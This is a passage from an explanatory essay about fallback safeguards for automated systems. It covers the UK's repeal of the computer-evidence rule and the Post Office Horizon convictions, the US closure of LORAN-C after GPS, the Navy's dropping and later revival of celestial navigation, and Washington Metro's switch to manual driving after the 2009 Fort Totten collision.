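The Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law, proposed repealing section 69 in a 1995 consultation and recommended it in a 1997 report, without suggesting a replacement in either. Christie lists the Commission's five complaints. The section did not address the main causes of error. It became harder to comply with as technology advanced. People who received records from someone else's computer could not vouch for that computer. The section applied to a computer's direct output but not to an expert who had relied on a computer, which seemed illogical. A lower court had also read the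 section so strictly that any malfunction would exclude the evidence, though the House of Lords reversed this in the breath-test case before the final report.

Some of these complaints conflict. Courts would exclude a lot of sound evidence if they applied the section strictly, because hardly anyone can prove that a large program is free of faults, but applying it loosely made the certificate a formality that took time and caught little. The Commission had a reasonable case that the section worked badly either way, but that was also a reason to write a better one.

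The first complaint matters most because it concerns how many errors the section caught. The Commission relied on a sentence by Colin Tapper, an Oxford law professor, who thought that nearly all computer errors are either noticed at once or caused by people entering wrong data. It inferred that section 69 dealt with faults people would usually notice anyway and missed the main problem, bad data.

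Christie objects that this counts errors without regard to which ones do harm. Developers fix most obvious faults quickly, so the faults that end up in court are usually latent. A small minority of errors can also include all the catastrophic ones. He also complains that the Commission added together two overlapping categories, which he compares to saying that most UK citizens are either English or women.

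More seriously, Christie accuses the Commission of misunderstanding or misrepresenting the experts it cited. He says they all wanted courts to concentrate on whether computer evidence was reliable, while the Commission concentrated on whether it was admissible. He also found that the Commission never distinguished hardware from software, much the same mistake that AECL had made in its 1983 analysis of the Therac-25. He quotes a 2020 paper by Littlewood and three colleagues, who knew of no practical example of non-trivial software that was perfect.

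Christie criticises the Commission's use of its sources but does not address whether the repeal was wrong. He shows that the Crown Prosecution Service, the Inland Revenue, the telephone company BT and the Department of Trade and Industry asked for repeal without replacement, as did the Post Office in a letter of July 1995. These organisations had computer records to rely on, and repeal would save them work. People who might have to dispute such records had no obvious representative.

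### How Horizon's figures became evidence of theft

Most post offices in Britain are small branches, often inside shops, run by self-employed *sub-postmasters*. In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, a computer system developed by a company that became part of Fujitsu. At the end of each accounting period, sub-postmasters counted their cash and stock and compared the total with Horizon's figure. If their total was lower, the Post Office treated the difference as a debt and generally expected them to pay it.

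Sub-postmasters had to complete the accounts to keep their branches open, even when they could not explain a shortfall. Some declared cash they did not have, hoping the error would correct itself. The Post Office could then charge them with false accounting as well as theft. Many pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a theft charge and a likely prison sentence.

Sub-postmasters could not have detected some of the faults. Christie describes the "receipts and payments mismatch" bug, which showed a branch a balanced account while the central system recorded a discrepancy for which the sub-postmaster was liable. In 2010 Post Office and Fujitsu staff met to discuss this bug, which had affected about 60 branches. One risk they listed in their notes was that branches might use the bug to blame Horizon for later discrepancies.

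Between 1999 and 2015, courts across the UK convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon. The Post Office itself brought about 700 of these prosecutions, using the right to prosecute privately that anyone has in England and Wales. It was therefore the alleged victim, investigator and prosecutor, and it also owned the system that produced the evidence.

Even a rare fault in Horizon could have done this much damage. As an invented example, suppose 12,000 branches drew up accounts every month and a fault created a large false shortfall in 1 account in 10,000. That would be about 14 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest sub-postmasters caused another 14, half of all large shortfalls would be false, even though Horizon was right 99.99% of the time. The presumption is flawed because, even if computers usually work, prosecutors pick accounts where something is wrong, and computer faults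 are more common among those than among accounts in general.

### Rebutting the presumption without the records

To rebut the presumption, a defendant needed some evidence that Horizon had gone wrong. Fujitsu held that evidence in a log of known errors and detailed records of what each branch's terminals had done, and ordinary sub-postmasters could see neither. The Post Office also told many of them that nobody else was having trouble, as AECL had told hospitals about the Therac-25. Each defendant went to court alone, so a fault that had affected dozens of branches looked like one person's excuse.

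Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, did contest the evidence at her trial in 2010. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's records, without much success. Her computer expert could describe ways Horizon might have failed but could not show that it had. The jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sentenced her to fifteen months in prison. The Post Office and Fujitsu had met about the mismatch bug shortly before the trial, but her lawyers did not know about the meeting.

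Getting the records took a civil case with 555 claimants, led by the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates and funded by outside investors. The Post Office at first disputed whether the error log was relevant, but the claimants eventually obtained it along with thousands of other technical records. In *Bates v Post Office* in December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". He also found that bugs had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu could change those accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. He compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on the claimants' legal and funding costs.

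So the presumption could be rebutted, but doing so took twenty years and cost tens of millions of pounds. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. Parliament quashed most of the rest together through an act in 2024, because separate appeals would have taken too long.

### Would section 69 have prevented the convictions?

Section 69 would have required the Post Office to produce a statement that Horizon was working properly. The Post Office produced such statements even without the requirement, but they did not protect anyone. A Fujitsu employee who gave evidence in the *Bates* case had written that the system was operating properly at all material times, or that any fault had not affected the information in it. This was almost word for word what section 69 had required before Parliament repealed it twenty years earlier. Fraser found that Fujitsu had used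 the same standard wording in statements in 2010.

Earlier convictions provide a rough test of the rule. Before Horizon, some branches used a simpler program called Capture, which the Post Office supplied from 1992 until 1999, while section 69 was in force. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that Capture relied on corrupted floppy disks and that "the program was wrong". He estimated that fewer than 30 people had such cases, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a copy of the official record. The first case was then on its way to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal. Flinders (2026) reported in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that the dispute was still going on in June.

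If those convictions were wrong, section 69 did not prevent them. But this is weak evidence, because there are few cases and the Post Office may have relied on paper accounts that the sub-postmasters had signed, which section 69 might not have covered.

Guilty pleas are another reason for doubt, because a rule about what a jury may see does little for a defendant who never has a trial. However, a defendant who knows the prosecution must prove its figures has less reason to plead guilty.

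The case for section 69 is stronger in trials like Misra's. Her lawyers were asking the right questions, and under section 69 they could have argued that the Post Office had not shown Horizon to be working. The court could have required someone from Fujitsu to give evidence about this instead of accepting a certificate. Knowingly signing a false certificate was a crime. A determined defence would probably have had a better chance of getting the error log. But a judge who followed the House of Lords might have accepted a confident engineer's assurance as enough.

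The prosecution's duty to disclose evidence that might help the defence should have protected defendants whether or not section 69 was in force. When the Court of Appeal quashed the 39 convictions, it relied on the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose. It found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating any shortfall on Horizon as a real loss and leaving the defendant to explain it. An organisation this sure of its software is unlikely to look for faults or tell defendants about them. The Post Office would also have been the one obtaining section 69 certificates, from the company that ran the software. The same misplaced confidence would therefore have weakened both safeguards, which is close to a common-cause failure.

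The repeal probably made a bad situation worse by removing one of the few occasions when someone had to ask whether Horizon worked. But section 69 would have stopped most of the convictions only if judges had applied it more strictly and defendants had been able to see the error log.

### Trying to restore a safeguard

When Parliament repealed section 69, it set no conditions for restoring it. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice acknowledged that the presumption that computers work correctly had last been looked at 25 years earlier. The ministry then issued a call for evidence, which closed in April 2025, asking whether the presumption was fit for purpose, how hard it was to rebut and what should replace it.

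The ministry's main difficulty was the amount of digital material in modern trials. Section 69, if restored unchanged, might now apply to text messages, emails and social media posts. The ministry warned that making prosecutors prove that every device was working could slow cases down, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*. The ministry therefore proposed to change the rule only for evidence that software *generates*, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud detection program. The presumption would still cover evidence that a device merely records, including photographs, messages and the contents of a phone. Breathalysers calculate their results with software, but the ministry put their readouts in this category too, so the boundary is partly a matter of convenience.

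Lawyers and engineers have offered alternatives:

- In 2020 the barrister Paul Marshall and colleagues, including Christie, Littlewood and Mason, proposed that anyone relying on computer evidence should first disclose records such as error logs and audits. If these raised doubts, that party would have to prove that the system was reliable.
- Alistair Kelman, whose book the Law Commission had quoted in its case for repeal, worked with Christie on a short amendment to the law. Kelman's *recommendations to government* describes their proposals as self-funding.

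Marshall's proposal suits the Horizon cases well, because the defendants' main problem was getting the records. It still depends on the prosecutor handing over an honest error log, which the Post Office was slow to do even in the High Court. Some lawyers are also wary of changing the law in response to one scandal. The law firm EMM Legal, in *‘Hard Cases Make Bad Laws’*, thought the consultation could lead to one of the biggest changes in prosecutors' obligations in a generation.

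By February 2026 the government had not announced a reform, and Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, tried to force one by amending the Victims and Courts Bill. Her Amendment 61 would have reinstated section 69. Parallel Parliament's transcript shows she withdrew it on 11 February after the minister, Baroness Levitt, indicated there might be another way forward.

She returned on 10 March with Amendment 21, which was better designed. It would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Most text messages would have been admitted without extra work. Rules of court would have had to give defendants a reasonable opportunity to challenge the rest. Lord Keen, for the Conservatives, agreed that the presumption should go and complained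 that the government had had long enough to consider it.

Lord Arbuthnot, another long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, had met Levitt and got the impression that she would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts work, rather than through the bill. He gave her the benefit of the doubt but pointed out that this would leave the presumption in place. He also read from a letter in which she described stricter requirements in other countries. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. He observed that criminal courts in those countries still functioned. Parallel Parliament's record of the debate shows that Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment too, without a vote, and the bill became law without either version.

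On 1 May 2026, the committee of judges and lawyers that writes the Criminal Procedure Rules discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer was working correctly (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, *1 May 2026 minutes*, 2026). It approved a narrower draft for ministers to discuss with the peers. The draft was meant to promote compliance with two existing sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. One sets conditions for using business documents as evidence. The other requires proof that information supplied by a person was accurate when a machine's output depends on it, and expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set.

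The draft therefore seems to concentrate on what people type in, the problem the Law Commission thought most important in 1995. It might help a defendant when a clerk has entered the wrong figure, but it would apparently do little for a defendant whose entries were all correct and whose software produced a false shortfall, as Horizon did.

Even this draft had not become law by the summer. The next set of changes, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, did not amend the part of the rules that the draft concerned. Those changes were made on 29 June and mostly took effect on 5 October. On its page for the call for evidence, the ministry still promises a summary of responses "in due course", and the call is now labelled as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government. As of December 2026, the presumption apparently remains the law. In the March debate, Baroness Kidron,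 an independent peer who supported both amendments, asked how people can contest a computer's evidence without proper access to the system that produced it. The Horizon defendants faced the same problem, and neither the 2026 act nor the June rules solves it.

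## Radio and celestial navigation after GPS

The Global Positioning System (GPS), a satellite network that the US military runs and lets anyone use, has mostly deserved its reputation for reliability, unlike the Therac-25 and Horizon, which were much less reliable than their owners claimed. By 1995 GPS could fix a position to within feet, and in 2015 Military Times reported that nobody had ever shut it off. Between 1998 and 2010, the Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars, and the Coast Guard closed LORAN-C, an older network of radio stations used for navigation. The Navy has since brought back some of the training, but LORAN-C is still closed.

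### Why satellite signals are easy to jam

A GPS receiver times the signals from several satellites and calculates its position from the delays. The satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, so their signals are extremely faint at the ground. Because radio power falls with the square of distance, a transmitter 20 kilometres away, a thousand times closer than a satellite, can match the satellite's signal with a millionth of the power. A jammer needs more power than this because receivers can pick GPS out of somewhat stronger noise, but it can still be small and cheap.

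Jamming drowns out the GPS signal, and solar storms can also disrupt it. Spoofing imitates the signal, which can be worse because the receiver may keep displaying a wrong position. Phone networks and stock exchanges get precise time from the satellites, so losing the signal also affects a lot of stationary equipment.

*Independent Assessment Team (IAT) Summary of Initial Findings on eLoran* (Parkinson, Doherty and colleagues, 2009) describes how Navy technicians in San Diego accidentally interfered with GPS for about three hours one afternoon in early 2007 by switching on a test signal. Ships lost the system they use to avoid collisions, two mobile phone base stations shut down, some 150 others worked poorly, and an emergency pager network failed. Nobody was hurt. The authorities took about 36 hours to locate the source to within a mile, long after the technicians had noticed their mistake.

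The satellites worked perfectly throughout, so their reliability record is a poor guide to how often users lose the signal. That failure rate is the one that matters when someone proposes removing a fallback.

### How LORAN-C worked

LORAN (long-range navigation) began in the Second World War. Its later version, LORAN-C, used chains of land-based transmitters that sent precisely timed low-frequency pulses (Mark, 2009, *Obama Seeks to Eliminate Loran Funding*). A ship's receiver compared the arrival times of pulses from two stations. If one pulse took 100 microseconds longer than the other to reach the ship, its station was 30 kilometres farther away, which placed the ship somewhere on a particular curve on the chart. Another pair of stations gave a second curve, and the ship was where the two crossed.

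The 24 American stations had a stated accuracy of a quarter of a nautical mile, or about 460 metres, according to *An evaluation of eLoran as a backup to GPS*. That is good enough in mid-ocean, but entering a harbour requires 20 metres. An upgraded version called *eLoran* added new transmitters, better clocks and a channel for broadcasting corrections. In tests in Boston Harbor, 95% of its positions were within 16.4 metres of the true location.

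LORAN is harder to jam than GPS. It transmits at 100 kilohertz, where the waves are three kilometres long and follow the ground, while GPS waves are about 20 centimetres long. An efficient aerial for such long waves has to be enormous, so a powerful jammer is hard to build and harder to hide. LORAN's transmitters are also on the ground and very powerful. *UK Armed Forces better protected with new jamming-proof navigation tech* (2026), a post by the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), gives their power as one to four megawatts. RNTF, an American charity that campaigns for backups to GPS, objects in the same post to the phrase "jamming-proof", because anyone can jam any radio signal with enough effort.

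LORAN and GPS shared no satellites, frequencies or control centres, so a fault or jammer that disabled one would probably leave the other working. Parkinson and colleagues expected a combined receiver to use GPS to calibrate eLoran whenever GPS was available, which would make the two systems slightly less independent. A spoofed GPS signal might then corrupt the backup as well.

The combined receiver would also switch to eLoran automatically when GPS failed. Parkinson and colleagues noted that older navigation skills were already fading because people who used GPS had fewer chances to practise them. eLoran would have avoided much of Bainbridge's problem, since its users would not have had to maintain those skills in case GPS failed.

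### The assessment team's recommendation

In August 2006 the US Department of Transportation commissioned an independent team to decide what to do with LORAN. GPS World pointed out that the team's chairman, Bradford Parkinson, was the founding director of the GPS programme, so he had no obvious reason to understate the value of satellites. In December the team unanimously recommended finishing eLoran and running it for 20 years as "the only cost-effective backup for national needs".

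The team had reviewed each alternative to GPS. Aviation's radio beacons helped only aircraft, while buoys, lighthouses and harbour pilots helped only ships near port. Local clocks could keep a phone network synchronised for a few seconds to several hours. Companies that tracked deliveries by GPS had no backup.

Most agencies told the team that their own backups were adequate. The team replied that each had considered only its own users. The user groups could justify keeping LORAN only collectively, so no agency had a strong reason to pay for it. The Coast Guard ran the stations, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) received the money to upgrade them, and from 2003 the two agencies belonged to different departments.

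A government committee adopted eLoran as the national backup to GPS in March 2007, and the Department of Homeland Security announced the decision in February 2008, as MarineLink's *DHS Adopts National Backup System to GPS* (2008) reported. The team's report came out only in 2009, after industry representatives fought for its release under the Freedom of Information Act.

By then the upgrade was about 70% complete and had cost $159 million. Finishing it would cost another $143 million, including four new transmitters. Dismantling the old network would cost $146 million, so the team called eLoran "free". That comparison favored eLoran because it left out a $289 million maintenance backlog. Elsewhere in the briefing, the team put the net investment at about $250 million.

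eLoran also had hardly any users. Old LORAN-C receivers were almost impossible to find, even second-hand, and the new ones were prototypes. The team admitted that most people would not buy a backup voluntarily. It warned that postponing the decision amounted to closing the system, because nobody would make or buy receivers for a network that might soon disappear.

### Obsolete in 2009

The new Obama administration reversed the decision within about a year of its announcement. Nextgov's *Obama proposes terminating system that backs up GPS* (2009) reported that a Homeland Security spokesman called LORAN-C "antiquated", although the department was still assessing whether GPS needed a backup. In May the White House listed LORAN-C among its proposed budget cuts in *Terminations, Reductions, and Savings*. It argued that GPS was a better replacement, that only a small group of long-time users remained,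 and that several departments had backups for their critical uses. It added that LORAN-C could not serve as a backup "in its current state" and that closing it "does not foreclose future development of a national back-up system".

The White House had a point about LORAN-C as it stood in 2009. A fallback helps only people equipped to use it, and few had receivers, so in the terms of the earlier example, LORAN-C's catch rate was probably close to zero. But the assessment team had recommended eLoran, whose catch rate could have risen a great deal if the government had committed to it and receivers had become cheap. Uncertainty about the system's future had discouraged people from using it, and the White House then cited the lack of users as a reason to close it.

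*LORAN-C Infrastructure & E-LORAN*, an official US government history, describes the conditions Congress set in the October 2009 law that allowed the LORAN-C network to close. The head of the Coast Guard first had to certify that the closure would not harm maritime safety, and the Secretary of Homeland Security had to certify that nobody needed the stations as a backup to GPS. The secretary's own department had already cut the funding, so this was a weak check. The Coast Guard began switching the network off in February 2010. Eight months later, Congress ordered the same department to complete a study of whether the country needed a single backup for GPS.

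### The savings and the cost of an outage

The White House expected to save $36 million in 2010 and $190 million over five years by closing the stations. FPRI's *Avoiding a Homeland Security Error That Could Leave the U.S. Flying Blind* (2010), a commentary from an American think tank, called the second figure dubious because it left out the cost of shutting down, demolishing and cleaning up the stations. If the Coast Guard had paid the full $146 million for decommissioning within those five years, the saving would have shrunk to $44 million.

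Estimates of what an outage would cost are much larger. The British government's *Landmark government investment to safeguard the essential signals we all rely on* (2025) says that losing satellite navigation for 24 hours could cost the UK economy £1.4 billion. The UK Space Strategy, partly reprinted in RNTF's *New UK Space Strategy has lots on Resilient PNT* (2026), estimates the cost of a week-long outage at £7.64 billion.

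If a one-day outage cost the United States about $1.8 billion, the same as it would cost Britain, a backup costing $36 million a year would pay for itself by preventing one such outage every fifty years. The American economy is several times larger, which strengthens the case. But this calculation assumes that the outage is nationwide and that the backup prevents all of the loss, which would require nearly everyone to own a receiver. The assessment team thought local jamming was the main threat and rated the risk to life as probably low.

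### Navigating by the stars

A navigator can also find a ship's position by measuring the height of stars above the horizon with a sextant and working through an almanac and volumes of tables. Done well, this gives a position to within about a mile and a half. It needs a clear sky and an accurate clock, but no radio signal or electricity, so it still works when a ship has lost all power, which would also disable an eLoran receiver.

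The US Naval Academy in Annapolis taught celestial navigation for more than a century. A curriculum review that began in 1996 judged the compulsory course outdated. The superintendent consulted the commanders of Navy ships, cut the course in 1998 and added lessons in computer navigation. Midshipmen were relieved, while older officers wrote angry letters to the Navy's professional magazine. In *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Navy dates the removal to 2006, probably because some lessons survived until then. The fleet also ended all its celestial navigation training in 2006.

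The Navy changed its mind in stages, partly out of concern about cyberattacks on navigation systems. The table combines the accounts of Arneson, Military Times and Ocean Navigator, a sailing magazine.

| Who | Training stopped | Training resumed | What returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship navigators | 2006 | 2011 | By about 2015, 26 hours at the Surface Warfare School, with sextant practice |
| Naval Academy midshipmen | 1998 (full course), 2006 (the rest) | 2015 | Three hours of theory |
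| Naval officer trainees at civilian colleges | 2000 | 2015, at three colleges | A similar short survey |
| Enlisted navigation specialists | 2006 | Planned for 2016 | Advanced training, including the sextant |

The Academy teaches three hours of celestial navigation, using slides, homework and tests, within a broader navigation course. Its spokeswoman told Ocean Navigator that midshipmen learn the concepts "but they do not learn to use the sextant". Arneson adds that nearly 600 midshipmen a year get some practical exposure on summer cruises, but most graduates probably could not find their position by the stars unaided.

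Lieutenant Commander Ryan Rogers, who taught navigation at the Academy, said the Navy had gone about ten years without teaching celestial navigation. Arneson puts the gap at more than 15 years for officers who joined by some routes. Reinstating the course does not train officers who have already graduated, and one who missed it in 2006 could be commanding a ship by now.

The Academy had kept its sextants but lacked instructors and teaching material. It got help from the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching celestial navigation, and an instructor there shared his materials. A private group, the Navigation Foundation, had tried to keep track of people who could teach the subject in an emergency, and at its peak it had more than 500 navigators. It disbanded in 2002 because, its founder said, the old navigators had all died.

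### The FAA's minimum network

Before GPS, aircraft navigated across the United States using ground beacons called VORs, whose signals let a pilot work out the aircraft's direction from the beacon. Most of these beacons are unnecessary when GPS is working normally. In 2016, the FAA published a plan to retire about 300 of its nearly 900 VORs and keep the rest as a minimum fallback network.

The FAA decided what its backup network of radio beacons had to achieve before deciding how many beacons to retire. An aircraft that loses GPS anywhere over the 48 contiguous states should be able to fly from beacon to beacon to an airport within 100 nautical miles where it can land without GPS. The FAA could then retire beacons that were not needed to meet this standard. The Coast Guard, by contrast, closed LORAN-C before the government had finished working out whether the country needed a backup for GPS.

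The FAA's choice was easier in some ways because many aircraft already carried the receivers, and the agency both ran the beacons and regulated the people who used them. But the beacons don't help ships or phone networks, and they help only pilots who stay in practice using them.

### Jamming and rebuilding up to 2026

Jamming is now far more common than when the Coast Guard closed LORAN-C. King's College London's *Reflections on UK spacepower* describes the loss of satellite navigation in the Ukraine war as "routine rather than exceptional" and notes growing reports of interference in the Nordic countries. Russia, China, South Korea and Saudi Arabia kept their LORAN systems when most western countries gave theirs up, according to *eLoran Surging as Protection for GNSS and Users* (2026) in the trade magazine Inside GNSS. One of the magazine's columnists, Dana Goward, also writes for RNTF's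 blog, so the magazine and the blog are not fully independent sources.

Britain is further along than any other western country in building a new system. According to British government slides in *Resilient PNT*, an RNTF presentation, 97% of the country's critical infrastructure depends on satellite navigation. In November 2025 the government committed £71 million to begin a national eLoran programme, and RNTF's *UK MOD moving on eLoran* (2026) reports that the system will have six fixed transmitter sites. The Space Strategy calls for independent layers that are not vulnerable to the same threats, an approach also known as defence in depth.

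Progress so far consists mostly of small contracts:

- Find a Tender (2025), the government's procurement site, lists an £800,000 contract with the engineering firm Roke for miniature receivers and antennas.
- Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *eLoran Timing Receivers* (2026) announces a £200,000 purchase of prototypes from Chronos Technology, which it describes as the only supplier developing a suitable system.
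- The defence ministry awarded £6 million to a group led by the company QinetiQ for a version that troops can take abroad. Its press release, *UK Armed Forces better protected with new jamming-proof navigation tech*, gives April 2028 as the target for a deployable system.

The main contract to build and operate the national network is still to come. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology (2025) expected it to run from April 2027 to December 2030. In 2006 the American assessment team thought it could have eLoran working in less than three years, but it already had stations, land and trained staff. Britain also has to rebuild a market for receivers. When only one company makes a suitable product, the buyer has little control over price or delay.

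A similar effort in the United States would be much larger. In 2006 the team priced a new transmitter at $15 million. At that price, replacing all 24 stations would cost $360 million, compared with the $83 million it would have taken to finish upgrading them. Some sites may be reusable, which would lower the cost, but prices have risen since 2006.

Congress has tried several times to preserve the option of a land-based backup for GPS. In December 2014, nearly five years after the shutdown began, it barred the Coast Guard's parent department from dismantling or disposing of LORAN's remaining infrastructure until certain conditions were met. It replaced that ban in February 2016 with new rules on disposal, and allowed the Coast Guard to work with other organisations on a backup that might include eLoran. In 2018 it told the Secretary of Transportation to provide a land-based backup for GPS's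 timing signals, but only "subject to the availability of appropriations".

The country apparently still has no such national system. Inside GNSS's *Congress Weighs the State of U.S. PNT* (2026) reported that five witnesses testified to a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026 about GPS and what might complement it. In December, RNTF's *GPS Backup at Home* (2026) still argued that the US military needed such a system. The White House was right in 2009 that closing LORAN-C would not prevent anyone from developing a national backup later, but nobody has finished one in the more than sixteen years since the shutdown.

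## Washington Metro's fifteen years of manual driving

Washington Metro trains normally drove themselves, but each had an operator in the cab who could take over. In June 2009 a train in automatic mode hit a stationary one near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. Because Metro had kept this manual fallback, it could then tell its operators to drive every train themselves, and they did so for more than fifteen years. But the fault was in the equipment that detects trains, which operators also relied on in manual mode.

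### Detecting trains and driving them

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, gives the fullest account of the collision in *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010).

Metro divides its track into about 3,000 electrical sections called *track circuits*, the longest of which is 1,565 feet. A transmitter at one end sends a signal through the rails to a receiver at the other. If the signal arrives, a relay shows that the section is empty. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal, so the relay shows that the section is occupied. A dead transmitter or a broken cable also stops the signal and makes an empty section look occupied, which delays trains but does not endanger them.

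The system uses this information to set a maximum speed for each train and sends the speed command through the rails. A train that receives no speed command stops.

Automatic driving is separate from speed enforcement. It starts the train, keeps it at or below the permitted speed and stops it at the platform, using markers between the rails to measure the remaining distance. In automatic mode, the operator watched the console and the track and braked if something went wrong. In manual mode, the operator accelerated and braked, but the same track circuits set the maximum speed and the system still enforced it.

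### The Fort Totten collision

Early on 17 June 2009, a maintenance crew replaced one of the two devices that connected circuit B2-304 to the rails. The new part came from a different manufacturer, and the crew had to raise the transmitter's power from 30% to 55% to make the circuit work. At that setting, an unwanted oscillation in the transmitter leaked through the metal equipment rack to the receiver, which registered it as the signal from the rails. The relay could then indicate that the section was empty when a train was standing on it. In later tests, the leak did not prevent the circuit from detecting trains at 30% or 60% power.

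For five days the circuit missed almost every train. Each train lost its speed commands there but coasted into the next section, where the system detected it again. There is no record of an operator reporting this. The control room's software raised alarms, but it raised about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week across the network and cleared any that nobody responded to within a minute. The crew had reported that the circuit was flickering between occupied and empty, and the maintenance centre opened a work order that nobody acted on. Metro was due to replace the circuit's old electronics in the week of the collision.

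On the afternoon of 22 June:

1. Train 214 was following another train closely towards Fort Totten. Its operator was driving manually and had slowed to about 25 mph, although the system allowed 45.
2. Once the whole train was on the faulty circuit, the system lost it and its speed commands dropped to zero. It was going too slowly to coast out, so it stopped there. The operator assumed that the train ahead was the reason.
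3. Train 112, in automatic mode, had stopped behind it. After about 17 seconds the system, which now showed the track ahead as empty, told train 112 to go at 55 mph.
4. The track curved, so the operator of train 112 could see part of the stationary train only from about 1,180 feet away, and all of it from 470 feet.
5. She applied the emergency brake, but her train hit the other at about 49 mph.

The train's operator and eight of her passengers died, and 52 people went to hospital. The NTSB calculated that she would still have hit the other train at about 24 mph if she had braked the instant it came fully into view, and at about 44 mph if she had braked three seconds later. She had probably learned to trust the automatic system, which must often have stopped and restarted her train in heavy traffic. When it stopped her train on this trip, she told passengers there was another train ahead,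 although she could not have seen it.

### What manual driving could fix

Manual driving would not have enabled the system to detect train 214. The NTSB found that the circuit failed to detect trains in either mode, and that a train's mode did not affect the speed commands sent to the train behind it. If the operator of train 112 had driven manually, her console would still have permitted 55 mph around the same curve.

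She might have chosen to drive more slowly. A rough calculation from the braking figures, assuming her train was travelling at 55 mph, suggests that an operator who took three seconds to react to the full view would have needed to be going below about 40 mph to stop in time. Manual driving can also keep operators more alert than watching a machine does, which was one of Bainbridge's concerns. But these benefits depend on how cautious operators are and how far ahead they can see the track.

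Manual driving may have contributed to the collision, since train 214 stopped inside the faulty section only because it was going so slowly. But congestion could have slowed an automatic train in the same way. The operator of train 214 was driving manually, against the rules, because he did not trust the automatic system to stop in the right place at platforms. In August 2008, Metro had removed him from service three times for manually stopping six-car trains at the marker for eight-car trains. After the collision, Metro made both manual driving and stopping at that marker compulsory.

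The best evidence that operators could prevent such a collision comes from 2005, when a track circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect two stationary trains in succession. Each time, the operator of the following train saw the danger and braked, stopping by their own estimates about 50 feet and 20 feet short. Both following trains had been in automatic mode, so operators were already a safeguard before Metro ordered manual driving, and that safeguard worked when they could see far enough ahead. Under the order, operators drove by hand but still depended on track circuits, the component that had failed.

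### Continuous checks on train detection

Metro's engineers had responded to the Rosslyn incident with two checks on track circuits, the component that later failed at Fort Totten. One improved an existing test, in which technicians placed a wire across the rails at one end of a circuit to imitate a train. The engineers found that a circuit could pass this test and still fail to detect a train in the middle, so they told technicians to test there too. None of the technicians interviewed after the Fort Totten collision mentioned this instruction. The NTSB concluded that the improved test would have exposed the faulty circuit before the collision.

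The other check was a program that searched the system's records for trains that had disappeared. It flagged any circuit that became empty less than three seconds after the next one became occupied, because even a four-car train could not clear a circuit that fast. Engineers ran it weekly for about a year, then handed it to the maintenance department with advice to run it monthly. Managers later said the department had done this, but Metro found no records of it. The Rosslyn circuit had been losing trains intermittently since at least 1988, so the data contained failures for the program to find. Like the blown fuses on the Therac-20, these failures did no harm until conditions changed.

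Metro let a check on the automation lapse without ever deciding to remove it. In July 2009 the NTSB, which called the train control system "susceptible to a single point failure", urgently recommended that Metro check train detection continuously, with alerts that would make trains stop or slow down as soon as the system lost track of a train. This could have caught the fault at Fort Totten on the morning it first appeared, whether operators or the automation were driving.

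Metro replied that nobody sold such a system. It began reviewing the program's results twice a day and developing automatic warnings. It also tested 1,482 circuits in late 2009 and found 82 with the same kind of leak as at Fort Totten, eight of them strong enough to need correction. METRO Magazine's *D.C. Metro completes 5 NTSB recs* (2012) reported that the board had closed the recommendations on continuous checks and on removing the faulty type of electronics. By July 2014 the board had closed 24 of its 29 recommendations, including one for a full safety analysis of train control, according to Progressive Railroading's *WMATA complies with three more NTSB safety recommendations* (2014).

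Manual driving continued for another ten years. Metro had ordered it until the "integrity and reliability" of the control system could be assured, but had not defined how to judge that. It had no equivalent of a reversion trigger for deciding when to withdraw a restored safeguard.

### The return of automatic driving

Metro had to persuade a new regulator, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), before it could restore automation. The oversight committee in place at the time of the Fort Totten crash could not compel Metro to act and needed Metro's permission to enter its property. The WMSC had the power to withhold its agreement and used it in 2025.

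Automatic driving on the Red Line was approved on 9 December 2024, and Metro, formally the Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA), announced the return on 15 December. WMATA's *Automatic Train Operations Update* (2025) said that automation had cut end-to-end travel time on the Red Line from 70 minutes to 66. Metro expected to save about $7 million in a year by using automation on every line. It argued that automation was safer because people drive past red signals. Since 15 December, trains on the manual lines had done so three times, while automatic trains on the Red Line had not done so.

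The argument is plausible, but those numbers barely support it. Metro's trains make about 1.15 million station stops a month, and automatic trains had made 674,249 by 5 April, roughly a sixth of the total for the period. At the manual rate, automatic trains would have passed about 0.6 red signals on average, so they had a better than even chance of passing none if automation made no difference.

The numbers for station overruns were much larger, and they favoured manual driving. An overrun happens when a train stops past the end of the platform and cannot let passengers on or off there. WMATA gave these counts:

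| Period | Overruns, Red Line in automatic | Overruns, all lines in manual |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December to 15 January | 84 | 24 |
| 16 January to 15 February | 69 | 24 |
| 16 February to 15 March | 46 | 25 |
| 16 March to 5 April | 13 | 17 |

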